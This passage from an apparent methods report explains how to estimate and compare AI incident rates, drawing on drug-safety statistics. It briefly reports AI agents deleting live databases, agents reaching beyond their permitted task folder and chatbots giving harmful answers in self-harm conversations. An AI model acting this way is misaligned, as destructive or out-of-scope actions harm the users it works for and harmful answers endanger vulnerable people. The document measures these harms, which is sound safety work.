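| Austin | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Atlanta | 2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Total | 27 | 37.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 |

The errors for the five cities add up to 10.9 crashes with separate rates and 9.2 with each of the other two methods. Pooling helped slightly, but partial pooling was no better than assuming the same rate for every city, because the cities' injury rates differ little beyond chance.

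All three methods forecast too many crashes. The shortfall of nine crashes could be due to chance, safer software or easier routes. Pooling across cities cannot correct for a change that affects all of them. Correcting for such a change requires adding a term for software version or time to the model, and the operator needs to log miles by version.

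## Estimating exposure and under-reporting

The forecasts for Waymo's taxis relied on published mileage and on crashes that companies must report. Most people who analyse AI incidents have neither. They have some reports, a rough idea of how much people use the product, and very little idea of what share of harms anyone reports. As before, these quantities are related as follows:

expected reports = exposure × reporting probability × harm rate

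The number of reports determines only the product of exposure, the incident rate and the share of incidents reported. Suppose a health assistant handles 40 million sessions in a year, and 40 reports say that it discouraged someone from seeking urgent care. If people report 1% of such incidents, there were 4,000, or 100 per million sessions. If people report half, there were 80, or 2 per million. No statistical test on the number of reports can distinguish these rates, because 40 reports are expected in both cases.

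Disproportionality analysis works without exposure data because it compares shares of reports, but it doesn't produce an incident rate. Estimating that rate requires outside information about exposure and how often incidents are reported.

### Why more reports do not help

Suppose the analyst knows exposure to within a factor of 2 and the reporting probability to within a factor of 10, both as 95% ranges. Suppose also that the errors are log-normal, so that a guess is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The analyst then knows the harm rate to within a factor F, where

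ln F = √[(ln 2)² + (ln 10)² + 1.96²/n]

and n is the number of reports. Only the last term shrinks as reports accumulate, and it is small to begin with.

| Reports | Exposure known within a factor of | Reporting known within a factor of | Harm rate known within a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 10 | 11.3 |
| 4,000 | 2 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 40 | 1 (exact) | 10 | 10.2 |
| 40 | 2 | 3 | 3.8 |

Collecting a hundred times as many reports, or knowing exposure exactly, would barely reduce the uncertainty in the estimated incident rate. A modest study of how often people report incidents would help far more. Standard software doesn't show this. Given 4,000 reports and a single figure for exposure, it will print an interval of about 3% either way, which reflects only random variation in the number of reports.

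Pooling across deployments doesn't help either, because it leaves reporting bias in place. An insurer that puts a "report this answer" button under every reply would collect more reports, and so look more dangerous, than one that hides its complaints form.

### Choosing a denominator

Companies count their users, but an AI product has several measures of use, and they grow at different speeds. This makes exposure harder to estimate than it first seems. Suppose an assistant that can act on its users' files causes 50 incidents in one year and 150 in the next. Tokens, in the last row, are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

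| Measure of use | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change in incidents per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 2 million | +50% |
| Sessions | 20 million | 80 million | −25% |
| Agent actions | 100 million | 1 billion | −70% |
| Tokens | 50 billion | 1.5 trillion | −90% |

Depending on the row, the assistant became 50% more dangerous or ten times safer. For deleted files, agent actions are probably the best measure of exposure. Tokens are usually a poor choice. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that reasoning models can use vastly more tokens for slightly better answers, and that Google's token totals include the AI built into ordinary searches.

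User counts can also change quickly. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and 850 million that December, so a rate for 2025 could differ almost threefold depending on which month's count is the denominator. OpenAI has since reported 1.2 billion, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that people with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the product more often over time, so the incident rate per user can rise even if each conversation is as safe as before.

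Even for driverless cars, industry-wide mileage is partly guesswork. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues count 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Total mileage for 2025 wasn't available, so they scaled up Waymo's. Waymo had driven about 49% of the industry's miles by one measure, and it accounted for 68% of the crash reports. They averaged the two shares and got 187 million miles, or about 5.4 crashes per million miles, down from 9.4 in 2024. Using 49% alone would give about 4.4, and using 68% alone about 7.5. The rate fell in every case, but by an uncertain amount.

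Some harms have no usage figure to scale up. Anyone can make deepfakes anonymously with free software, for example. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates exposure to them by counting the "stars" that programmers gave eight deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, with each star losing half its value every two years. This measures programmers' interest in the tools, which may have little to do with how many fake videos the public sees.

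Even when total use is known, model updates make incident rates harder to interpret. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in August 2025 and again in October, so an annual rate averages over systems with different failure rates. Splitting use by the model each person selected wouldn't entirely solve this, because the selected model may not be the one that answered. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), ChatGPT now passes some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

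### What changes the chance of a report

In drug safety, publicity raises reporting, because a warning prompts doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. Reporting can also change with time since launch. In the 1980s, J. C. P. Weber observed that reports on new anti-inflammatory drugs rose for about two years and then fell, although doctors went on prescribing them. Later studies found that many newer drugs don't follow this pattern, so analysts can't apply a standard correction for a product's age.

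AI incident reporting depends heavily on who is paying attention. At the AIID, 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, or 84%. If a few of them change jobs or take up a new topic, the counts will change. Kumar and colleagues report that the largest block of sources in the Agent Incident Registry comes from one independent research site. Vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes are also more visible there, so a company can look worse because it is more open.

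Language and fame also affect which incidents get reported. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. In their data, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet. Some of that must reflect how heavily ChatGPT is used, but nobody can say how much. The Agent Incident Registry doesn't record the language of its sources or the country of each incident, so its users can't measure this bias.

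Incentives can also make reporting depend on an incident's outcome. Mengesha and colleagues looked at cyberattacks on large financial firms in Verizon's annual survey of security incidents. Confirmed data breaches made up about 87% of the firms' recorded incidents in one year and 96% in the next. Attackers surely succeed less often than that. The recorded share is probably so high because firms have to investigate and disclose breaches but can deal with failed attacks quietly.

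Recent counts are also incomplete because reports arrive late. For autonomous vehicles in the AIID, the average delay is 170 days. If delays follow a log-normal curve, the parameters Abraham and colleagues fitted imply that 59% of eventual reports arrive within 30 days and 88% within a year. An analyst who has three reports of incidents that happened 30 days ago should therefore expect about five eventually (3/0.59). This correction, which epidemiologists call nowcasting, accounts for late reports but not for incidents that nobody reports.

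Adjusting for publicity is harder. In their study of deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues included Google searches for "deepfake" in the model to account for the part of the rise in incidents due to public attention. The adjusted series jumps in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts do. But people also search for deepfakes because deepfakes have harmed someone, so removing everything that moves with attention can remove part of the real increase.

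### Harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues show what an estimate can look like when incident reports are almost useless. For their question about US users and self-harm, described earlier, they used usage figures to estimate how many conversations a year involved a harmful response:

- ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers drew straight lines between such figures.
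- About 18% of users were in the United States.
- ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to 60%. Dividing by this share gives 34 million US weekly users of all chatbots at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
- OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to every week and every chatbot gives 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
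- The share of undesired responses was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm rose by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level. Mengesha and colleagues call this trend "mitigating", meaning that exposure grows while harm per exposure falls.

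Each year's harm estimate is exposure multiplied by a failure share, so exposure largely cancels out of this ratio. If the true prevalence were 0.3% instead of 0.15%, both years' totals would double and the ratio would still be 0.56. This is reassuring because the 0.15% is doubtful. OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can greatly change the figures for such rare conversations. For example, a detector that catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.07% of other users would report 0.15% when the true figure is 0.10%.

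But it also means the trend depends almost entirely on the three failure shares. These come from OpenAI's tests, which use conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong, and OpenAI states that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The totals of 2.4 and 4 million could therefore be many times too high. The ratio is right only if failures in real conversations fell in the same proportion as failures in the tests.

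Different tests give conflicting results on the improvement. The next table shows OpenAI's figures, including two from its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), alongside results that Futurism reported from a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

| Models compared | Measure | Change in undesired answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August to October | Estimate from real traffic | −65% |
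| GPT-5, August to October | Automated test on suicide and self-harm | −61% (23% to 9%) |
| GPT-5, August to October | Older test on self-harm intent | −47% (12.6% to 6.7%) |
| GPT-5, August to October | Older test on self-harm instructions | −44% (19.5% to 11.0%) |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 of October | Clinicians' ratings | −52% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 of August | Campaign group's test, including eating disorders | +21% (52 to 63 of 120) |

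The estimate assumes that undesired answers fell by 87% between GPT-4o and the October model, from 60% to 8%. The clinicians found a fall of only 52%. If they were right and the August-to-October improvement was 61%, the August model was about 23% worse than GPT-4o. That is close to the campaign group's result, although the tests used different questions. Recalculating the estimate with these figures gives 6.3 million harmful conversations in 2025 and a ratio of 0.86 instead of 0.56, so harm per conversation still falls, but by 14% instead of 44%.

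To express their uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues treated each harm figure as correct to within a factor of 2 and each exposure figure as correct to within a factor of 1.5. They drew random values from these ranges and classified each draw. They reported weights of 58.6% for "mitigating", 9.8% for "escalating" and 31.6% for "unclassifiable".

The 58.6% is a deliberately cautious score, not the probability that harm per conversation fell. The weights imply that about 82% of draws showed a fall and 14% a rise. The method keeps only the difference, about 68 percentage points, divides it between the two categories in proportion to their shares, and moves the rest to "unclassifiable". The draws also treat harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers had calculated one from the other. The two factors are rough judgements.

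Incident databases add little support. Matching AIID entries rose from two to 12, which the researchers call consistent with rising harm. But their procedure for database counts is to abstain if either year has fewer than three matches.

### Does a stable bias cancel?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than levels because stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods. The identity shows when this is true. Dividing one year's reports by the previous year's gives

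ratio of reports = ratio of exposures × ratio of reporting probabilities × ratio of harm rates

If the reporting probability is the same in both years, it cancels out when the analyst compares their incident rates, so the analyst doesn't need to know it. Under this assumption, if reports on the health assistant rise from 40 to 80 while sessions rise from 40 million to 120 million, the incident rate per session has fallen by a third.

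| Reporting probability | Harms per million sessions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in both years | 10 to 6.7 | −33% |
| 10%, then 20% | 10 to 3.3 | −67% |
| 10%, then 5% | 10 to 13.3 | +33% |

A drop in the reporting rate from 10% to 6.7% would fully explain the apparent improvement. A new complaints form or the loss of one keen contributor could cause such a drop.

The trend is better known than the level only if the errors in the two years' estimated reporting probabilities are strongly correlated. Suppose again that the analyst knows each year's probability within a factor of 10, and let ρ be the correlation between the two errors on the logarithmic scale. The ratio of the two probabilities is then known within a factor of 10 raised to the power √(2(1 − ρ)). This factor is about 2 when ρ is 0.95, so the trend is much better known than the level. It is 10 when ρ is 0.5, which makes the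 two equally uncertain, and about 26 when ρ is 0, which makes the trend more uncertain than the level.

Abraham and colleagues tested how well media-based counts follow a more complete record. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the AIID recorded 0 to 4 incidents. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for delays raised it to 0.20 at most, which was not statistically significant.

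Some of this weakness is unavoidable with such small counts. If the state recorded an average of nine crashes a month, with a standard deviation of five, and each crash had the same 7% chance of appearing in the AIID, the correlation would be about 0.4. The two series also cover different events, since the AIID includes some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. The result is evidence against stable monthly reporting, but it doesn't show how much reporting varies from year to year, which is what matters for an annual trend.

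Company data can have the same problem. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its definitions and tools will change. The FBI's annual report on internet crime first included a section on AI in 2025. It listed about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI, with no matching figure for 2024.

### An index for insurers of AI agents

Trout and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the whole industry, to help insurers judge whether general-purpose AI is becoming more reliable per unit of use. Their incident index averages four series: AIID incidents, lawsuits, and moderation measures, such as banned accounts, at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their usage index combines ChatGPT and Gemini users, ChatGPT messages, tokens, and business spending on AI models, which gets double weight. Each series starts from its 2023 level where data exist.

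By 2025 the incident index was 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index was 19.3 times its 2023 level, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to 19.6% of the 2023 level. When Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation leaving out one series at a time, the result ranged from 11.2% to 30.9%. Incidents per unit of use fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two series.

This shows that the fall doesn't depend on a single source, but it can't detect a bias that the sources share. If the true harm rate had stayed constant, reporting would have had to fall to about a fifth of its 2023 level. That is a large drop, but Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of media attention in the AIID. If so, the real improvement is smaller than the index indicates.

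The result also depends on which series are compared. AIID incidents per dollar of business spending fell to 8.7% of the 2023 level, but most of those incidents involve consumers, so the two series describe different uses of AI. The only comparison within one company is between OpenAI's moderation actions, which grew 5.1 times from 2024 to 2025, and its daily messages, which grew 5.8 times. The ratio of actions to messages fell by only 12.5%. This ratio is also biased, because a company that looks harder for violations finds more of them.

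In the published ranges, the incident index rises from 3.77 to 5.94 when the AIID series is removed. Removing one of four positive numbers can raise a plain average by at most a third, which here would be to about 5.0, so the index probably handles missing 2023 figures in a way the description omits. The self-harm estimate and the driverless-car figures also show harm growing more slowly than use, so a fall is plausible, but the 80% figure deserves little weight.

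### Measuring what goes unreported

The best remedy is for the company to search its own logs. Suppose 1% of the health assistant's 40 million sessions, or 400,000, involve urgent symptoms. Reviewers read a random 20,000 of these and find eight in which the assistant discouraged urgent care. This implies about 160 such answers in the year, with a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 315, so the 40 reports represent about 25% of them (range 13% to 58%). Reading 20,000 conversations has reduced the uncertainty about the reporting rate from a factor of 10 to a factor of a little over 2.

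This kind of audit counts bad answers, not injuries. To learn whether members stayed at home, the insurer would have to contact them or check their medical claims. The reporting probability may also differ between bad answers and injuries, since someone who ended up in hospital is more likely to complain.

Surveys can reach people who never complained. Mengesha and colleagues cite research for the US Federal Trade Commission that found only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organisation. They use this rate to estimate the number of victims of a type of cryptocurrency investment scam that often involves AI-generated media. From about 42,000 complaints to the FBI in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025, they estimate roughly 850,000 and 1.24 million victims.

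The multiplier of 20 is probably too high here. The surveys date from 2005 to 2017, and victims in the 2024 complaints lost an average of about $138,000. People who lose that much are more likely to contact the authorities than people who paid for a fake diet pill. The multiplier also doesn't help estimate the trend, since multiplying both years by 20 leaves the increase at about 1.5 times.

Capture–recapture estimates the missing cases from the overlap between two lists. Biologists developed it to count animals: they mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If one source records n₁ incidents, another records n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

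N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose members report 40 incidents, emergency doctors report 30, and 12 are on both lists. The doctors' list contains 12 of the members' 40, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, there were 100 in total. The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 are on neither list. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 65 to 130.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Severe incidents usually break this assumption. Suppose there were 20 severe incidents, each with an 80% chance of appearing on any given list, and 180 mild ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each list would have 34 incidents, with 14.6 in common, and the formula would give 79 instead of 200. Applying it separately to severe and mild incidents would recover the correct totals of 20 and 180, if the records include severity.

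*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a more elaborate version. It divides incidents into groups, notes which of several reporting systems recorded each incident, and models both the number of incidents and the number of deaths in each. An analyst of AI incidents could model the number of people harmed in the same way. The method assumes that the same reporting systems operate in every group. That assumption would fail if incidents were grouped by year and a new AI incident database opened partway through the study period.

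The AIID and the OECD monitor are a poor pair of lists for estimating under-reporting from their overlap, because both depend mainly on news articles. An incident that no journalist covers is likely to be missing from both, so a large overlap would make the databases look more complete than they are. Members' complaints and hospital records would be a better pair.

Any such method needs testing, but real data seldom include the true total. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) deals with this by hiding known cases. Its method estimates how many crashes involved animals from the other details in each record, without relying on the box that police tick for an animal. To test it, the researchers relabelled 25%, 50% or 75% of confirmed animal crashes as ordinary ones and compared the estimated undercount with the known one. An insurer could do the same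 with complaints that staff had marked as caused by the assistant. This would show whether the method can find missing cases that resemble the recorded ones, though cases that really went unreported may be different.

### Bounds and abstention

When none of these remedies is available, an analyst can report a range without choosing a best estimate. Suppose the health assistant had between 20 and 80 million sessions, and people reported between 5% and 50% of incidents. Forty reports then imply between 40/(80 × 0.5) = 1 and 40/(20 × 0.05) = 40 harms per million sessions. Economists call this partial identification, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) lists it among the methods suited to incident databases. The analyst has to justify only the limits, because the bounds, unlike a prior, don't make the middle of the range more probable than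 the ends.

The number of reports gives a lower bound on the number of incidents, with hardly any assumptions. If the 40 reports are genuine and distinct, at least 40 incidents occurred. Mengesha and colleagues use database counts as a minimum in the same way, discarding random draws that fall below them. This has almost no effect for self-harm, because even the highest AIID count, 110,025, is less than 3% of their estimate for 2025.

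Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, or when experts can't agree on one. They also leave a trend unclassified when they can't establish its direction. In the Verizon data, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects a change in which organisations contributed data. The number of attempted attacks was also unknown, so the researchers left the trend unclassified.

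By the same rule, the analyst with 40 reports at the start of this section should abstain, because the harm rate is known only to within a factor of 11.3 in either direction. That is a 128-fold range, just over the limit. Having 4,000 reports would narrow the range only to about 123-fold, while learning the reporting probability to within a factor of 3 would narrow it to about 14-fold.

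## Comparing deployments that were not randomly assigned

An analyst who knows every incident and every use can still misjudge which of two systems is safer. Suppose AI agents A and B each handle 10 million uses in a year. Some uses are high-risk, such as changing a live database, and others are low-risk, such as formatting a spreadsheet.

| | A: incidents | A: rate per million | B: incidents | B: rate per million |
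|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | 90 in 9 million | 10 | 12 in 1 million | 12 |
| Low-risk uses | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 18 in 9 million | 2 |
| All uses | 91 in 10 million | 9.1 | 30 in 10 million | 3.0 |

A has the lower rate in both kinds of use, but its overall rate is three times B's because people give A most of the dangerous work. They may do so because A is better at it. This is Simpson's paradox again, as in the rosiglitazone trials. The cause here is confounding, since the kind of use affects both the choice of system and the chance of an incident. A randomised trial prevents this by leaving the choice to chance.

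### What else differs between deployments

Deployments differ in their users as well as their tasks. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) give the example of a developer whose familiarity with a project may affect both which coding assistant they open and whether the resulting fix works.

Deployments also differ in their safeguards. In a hypothetical example from Srivastava and Sah, a lender's model makes errors on 3% of 1,000 loan applications a month. The same model causes 25.5 incidents a month if 85% of its errors take effect, but only 4.5 if human reviewers catch 85% of them. Whether the analyst should adjust for the reviewers depends on the question. A customer choosing between finished products should treat the safeguards as part of the product, while a developer comparing base models should compare deployments with similar safeguards.

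An agent's surroundings can matter more than its model. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the hazard blamed in the report. For the deletion at Replit, the hazard was a test suite that shared the live database, and in the control the tests used a temporary one. Agents built on five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. The rate of harm with the hazard differed less than twofold between models, while removing the hazard cut the rate at least 18-fold. If one company's customers keep their test and live databases apart and another's don't, that difference could easily outweigh any difference between the companies' models.

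### Why a pooled model can be precise and wrong

Shrinkage doesn't help with confounding. Suppose the analyst gives A and B the same prior, Gamma(6, 1), which has a mean of 6 incidents per million uses and the weight of 1 million uses. The estimates are 97/11 = 8.8 for A and 36/11 = 3.3 for B, and the posterior probability that A's rate is higher is more than 99.99%. A's overall rate is in fact higher, but someone who moved a high-risk task from A to B because of this result would raise the risk.

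More data makes the mistake look more convincing because it narrows the interval without removing the bias. The ratio of the overall rates is 3.0, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 4.6. With ten times as many uses and incidents, the interval would be 2.7 to 3.5. Jin and Syrgkanis similarly say that estimates based only on usage logs have low variance but are biased by how people chose their models. A hierarchical model can correct the bias only if it includes a term for the kind of use, which the logs would have to record.

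### Stratifying and matching

If the logs record the kind of use, the simplest remedy is stratification, which compares A with B within each kind of use and then combines the comparisons. If half of each system's uses were high-risk, A would have 5.5 incidents per million and B would have 7.0. The Mantel-Haenszel method, adapted to rates, gives a ratio of 0.79 with an interval of 0.44 to 1.40. The estimate now favours A, but the interval is wide because each system has little data on the kind of use that is most common for the other. Stratification also assumes that uses within a stratum are alike. If A's high-risk uses are mostly payments and B's are mostly test databases, the bias remains.

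Drug-safety researchers have to adjust for many characteristics at once. Dabigatran and warfarin both prevent blood clots and can cause bleeding. *Controlling Confounding in a Study of Oral Anticoagulants* reports 48 major bleeds per 1,000 patient-years among people who started dabigatran and 78 among those who started warfarin. But it also found that the dabigatran patients tended to be younger and to have less kidney disease and less previous bleeding in the upper gut.

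A matched cohort deals with this by pairing each new user of one drug with a similar new user of the other. Researchers often match on the propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics would receive the first drug. The method assumes that the records include every important difference, and that both drugs have some users of each type.

The FDA's Sentinel system makes such comparisons with insurance claims and other health records held by partner organisations. In 2012, its pilot, Mini-Sentinel, examined dabigatran after reports of bleeding. According to the Sentinel Initiative, bleeding rates did not appear to be higher than with warfarin. The FDA (2014) then compared matched new users of the two drugs among more than 134,000 Medicare patients and found that major bleeding in the stomach and gut was more common on dabigatran (hazard ratio 1.28, interval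 1.14 to 1.44). Strokes, bleeding in the brain and deaths were less common.

Better adjustment probably explains part of the reversal, since the pilot's analysis could not rigorously control for confounding. Age may explain the rest. All the Medicare patients were at least 65, compared with about two-thirds in the earlier analysis, and in the trial behind dabigatran's approval, the drug's extra risk of gut bleeding rose with age. When an analyst of AI incidents gets different results for two groups of users, the same two explanations are possible: confounding or a real difference in effect.

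In 2023 the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour among people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Individual trials had too few cases, so the FDA (2026) pooled 91 of them, with 107,910 patients, and found no increase in risk. It also used Sentinel's records to compare about 1.16 million diabetes patients starting a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million starting another type of diabetes drug. The Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* reports a hazard ratio of 0.93 for self-harm, with an interval of 0.81 to 1.08. The comparison group had 1.22 cases per 1,000 patient-years, so the upper limit corresponds to about one extra case per 10,000 patient-years. In January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

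The choice of comparison group mattered a lot in that study because people starting another diabetes drug resemble people starting a GLP-1 drug far more than the general public does. An equivalent AI study would compare customers who start using A for a task with customers who start using B for the same task in the same month. Following both groups from first use matters because customers who found a reason to leave a product are no longer among its long-standing users.

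AI logs also allow a kind of matching that health records don't. Many models choose words partly at random, so they can answer the same prompt differently each time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness to measure whether users leave after a model refuses a request, by comparing near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Much of the variation in refusals was therefore due to chance. In 7 of the 13 cases with enough data, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The effect also depended on the users. For GPT-4o, it was among the largest in general traffic but only 2.9 points in a sample with more risky prompts. An analyst could use the same method to see what follows a wrong answer, but not to compare two different models, because users weren't assigned to models at random.

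Another option is to give every system the same tasks, which prevents confounding by use when comparing models. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, followed 200 agents, built on nine models, through the same 18 tasks. An agent that had opened an unneeded file in its task folder had 1.96 times the odds of then going beyond the folder, after adjustment for the model, the task and how far the agent had got. This association doesn't show that opening extra files causes the later behaviour, since an agent that is stuck may do both. Jiang and Colditz also caution that their tasks may not represent real deployments.

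### Comparing users with themselves

Some differences between people never appear in the records, but self-controlled designs avoid many of them by comparing different periods in the same person's history. Anything about the person that stays constant, such as genes or long-standing habits, cancels out.

Researchers used this approach to study intussusception, a form of bowel obstruction, after vaccination against rotavirus. The manufacturer withdrew the first vaccine, RotaShield, in 1999 because it caused 1 or 2 extra cases per 10,000 infants. *Risk of Intussusception after Rotavirus Vaccination* (Yih, 2014) reports that the trials of each of RotaShield's two successors included more than 60,000 children and found no increased risk. Mini-Sentinel's *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination In U.S. Infants* explains that these trials were large enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's,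 but not one ten times smaller.

*Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) covers 507,874 first doses of one successor, RotaTeq. The main analysis included only vaccinated children and compared the period just after a dose with another period for the same child. The estimate was about 1.5 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 first doses, with an interval of 0.2 to 3.2. A conventional cohort analysis of the same data gave 1.2. At a rate of 1.5 per 100,000, there would be about 0.45 extra cases in a trial that vaccinated half of its 60,000 children.

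Suppose an update to a coding agent may cause it to delete files during the first week, while it rebuilds its index of each customer's project. Customers install the update on different dates. There are 14 deletions in the first week after installation and 10 in the following three weeks. The rate ratio is

(14/7) / (10/21) = 4.2

with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 9.5. Customers with messy projects may have more deletions, but they have messy projects in all four weeks.

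Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Core Concepts*, list three key assumptions for one common version, the self-controlled case series:

- The harm is rare, or repeated harms are independent of one another.
- The harm doesn't change the chance of later exposure. A customer who has just lost files might postpone an update, which would leave too few deletions in the weeks before it. Using only the weeks after the update avoids this problem.
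- The harm doesn't end the observation. Kireyev's results suggest that this could fail for AI, because some users leave after a single refusal. Customers who leave after losing files can have no deletions in later weeks, so the first week looks worse than it was.

Other causes that change over time can still bias the result. If every customer received the update on the day a new attack appeared, the design could not separate their effects. Staggered update dates help, because the attack then falls in different weeks of different customers' records. The design works best for short-lived effects. If an update permanently raises the rate of deletions, the first week will look no worse than the other three.

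### Outcomes that should not differ

A negative control is a comparison in which the treatment cannot have had an effect, so any difference must come from bias or chance. The classic example is *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006), a study of 72,527 people aged 65 and over. During the influenza season, vaccinated people had 0.56 times the risk of death of unvaccinated people. Before the season, when the vaccine had almost no influenza to prevent, the ratio was 0.39. Healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated, and this bias was large enough to explain the entire apparent benefit during the season. Adjusting for recorded diagnoses moved the estimates further from 1.

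Other studies have failed in the same way. The systematic review *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* found that nearly half of the studies it examined still showed a significant benefit from vaccination outside the influenza season after adjustment.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a negative control that detects bias. The treatment must not affect the control, and the control must be subject to the same bias as the outcome of interest. The second condition is harder to meet. For example, complaints about billing could show that A's customers complain more readily than B's, but probably not that they do riskier work.

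A period before the change is often a better control for AI. Suppose accounts that opted into an agent's autonomous mode had 1.8 times as many incidents as other accounts in the following month, but already had 1.6 times as many in the month before. Most of the difference then came from which accounts opted in. Dividing 1.8 by 1.6 leaves a ratio of about 1.1, provided the two groups' rates would otherwise have changed in the same proportion.

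With many negative controls, an analyst can also measure how large the bias tends to be. The analyst calculates the log ratio for each control, finds the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the bias, and replaces the usual test statistic with

z = (log ratio − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the log ratio of interest. If μ is 0.3 and σ is 0.4, the threefold difference between A and B has a z of 1.8 instead of 5.3, and is no longer significant. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* mentions ingrown nails as a control for dabigatran and warfarin, since neither drug should cause them. The original publication on this method used 37 controls for one study and 67 for another, and few AI analysts could find that many.

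The same check reveals bias in voluntary reports. *Empirical-Null Calibration Challenges Comparative CNS Safety Signals for Androgen-Receptor Pathway Inhibitors* used the FDA's reports to test four prostate-cancer drugs against 18 events that the drugs should not affect. Of the 72 drug-event pairs, 41 were nominally significant, when chance alone would produce about four. In 34 of the 41, the drug had fewer reports than expected, so bias in such data can hide a real harm as well as produce a false signal of one.

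### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

After adjusting for everything in the logs, the analyst can ask what kind of unrecorded difference would explain the remaining ratio. Suppose a hidden factor is at most p times as common among A's uses as among B's, and multiplies the risk of an incident by at most q. It can then inflate the ratio by at most

p × q / (p + q − 1)

The E-value is the answer when p and q are equal. Setting the expression to the observed risk ratio RR and solving gives

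E-value = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

For a ratio below 1, the analyst takes the inverse before calculating the E-value. The overall ratio of 3.0 between A and B has an E-value of 5.5. High-risk uses are 9 times as common at A as at B, and within A they are 10 times as dangerous as other uses. Both figures are well above 5.5, and together they could inflate the ratio by a factor of up to 9 × 10/18 = 5.

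The gut-bleeding result for dabigatran has an E-value of 1.9, or 1.5 for the lower end of its interval, so a moderate difference in frailty between the two groups could explain it. For common outcomes, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* advises taking the square root of an odds ratio before calculating the E-value. Jiang and Colditz's odds ratio of 1.96 becomes 1.4, which has an E-value of 2.1, or only 1.2 for the lower end of its interval.

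A large E-value doesn't prove an effect. The ratio of 0.39 for deaths before the influenza season has an E-value of 4.6, though the vaccine can't have caused that difference. An E-value is useful when the analyst compares it with the strength of a specific suspected confounder, such as the share of high-risk work. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) cites a sample of 69 papers that did not use E-values, 52 of which did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

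### Randomising a staged release

AI developers can still assign users at random after release, an option drug regulators usually lose once a medicine is on sale. Many companies release a new version to a small share of users first. If a company picks those users at random and keeps the rest on the old version for the same period, it has a randomised trial. It should assign whole accounts to one version, or whole organisations if colleagues share work, because a person who sees both versions may carry the effects of one into sessions with the other.

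The difficulty is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate λ₀ to λ₁ at the usual 5% level, each version needs roughly

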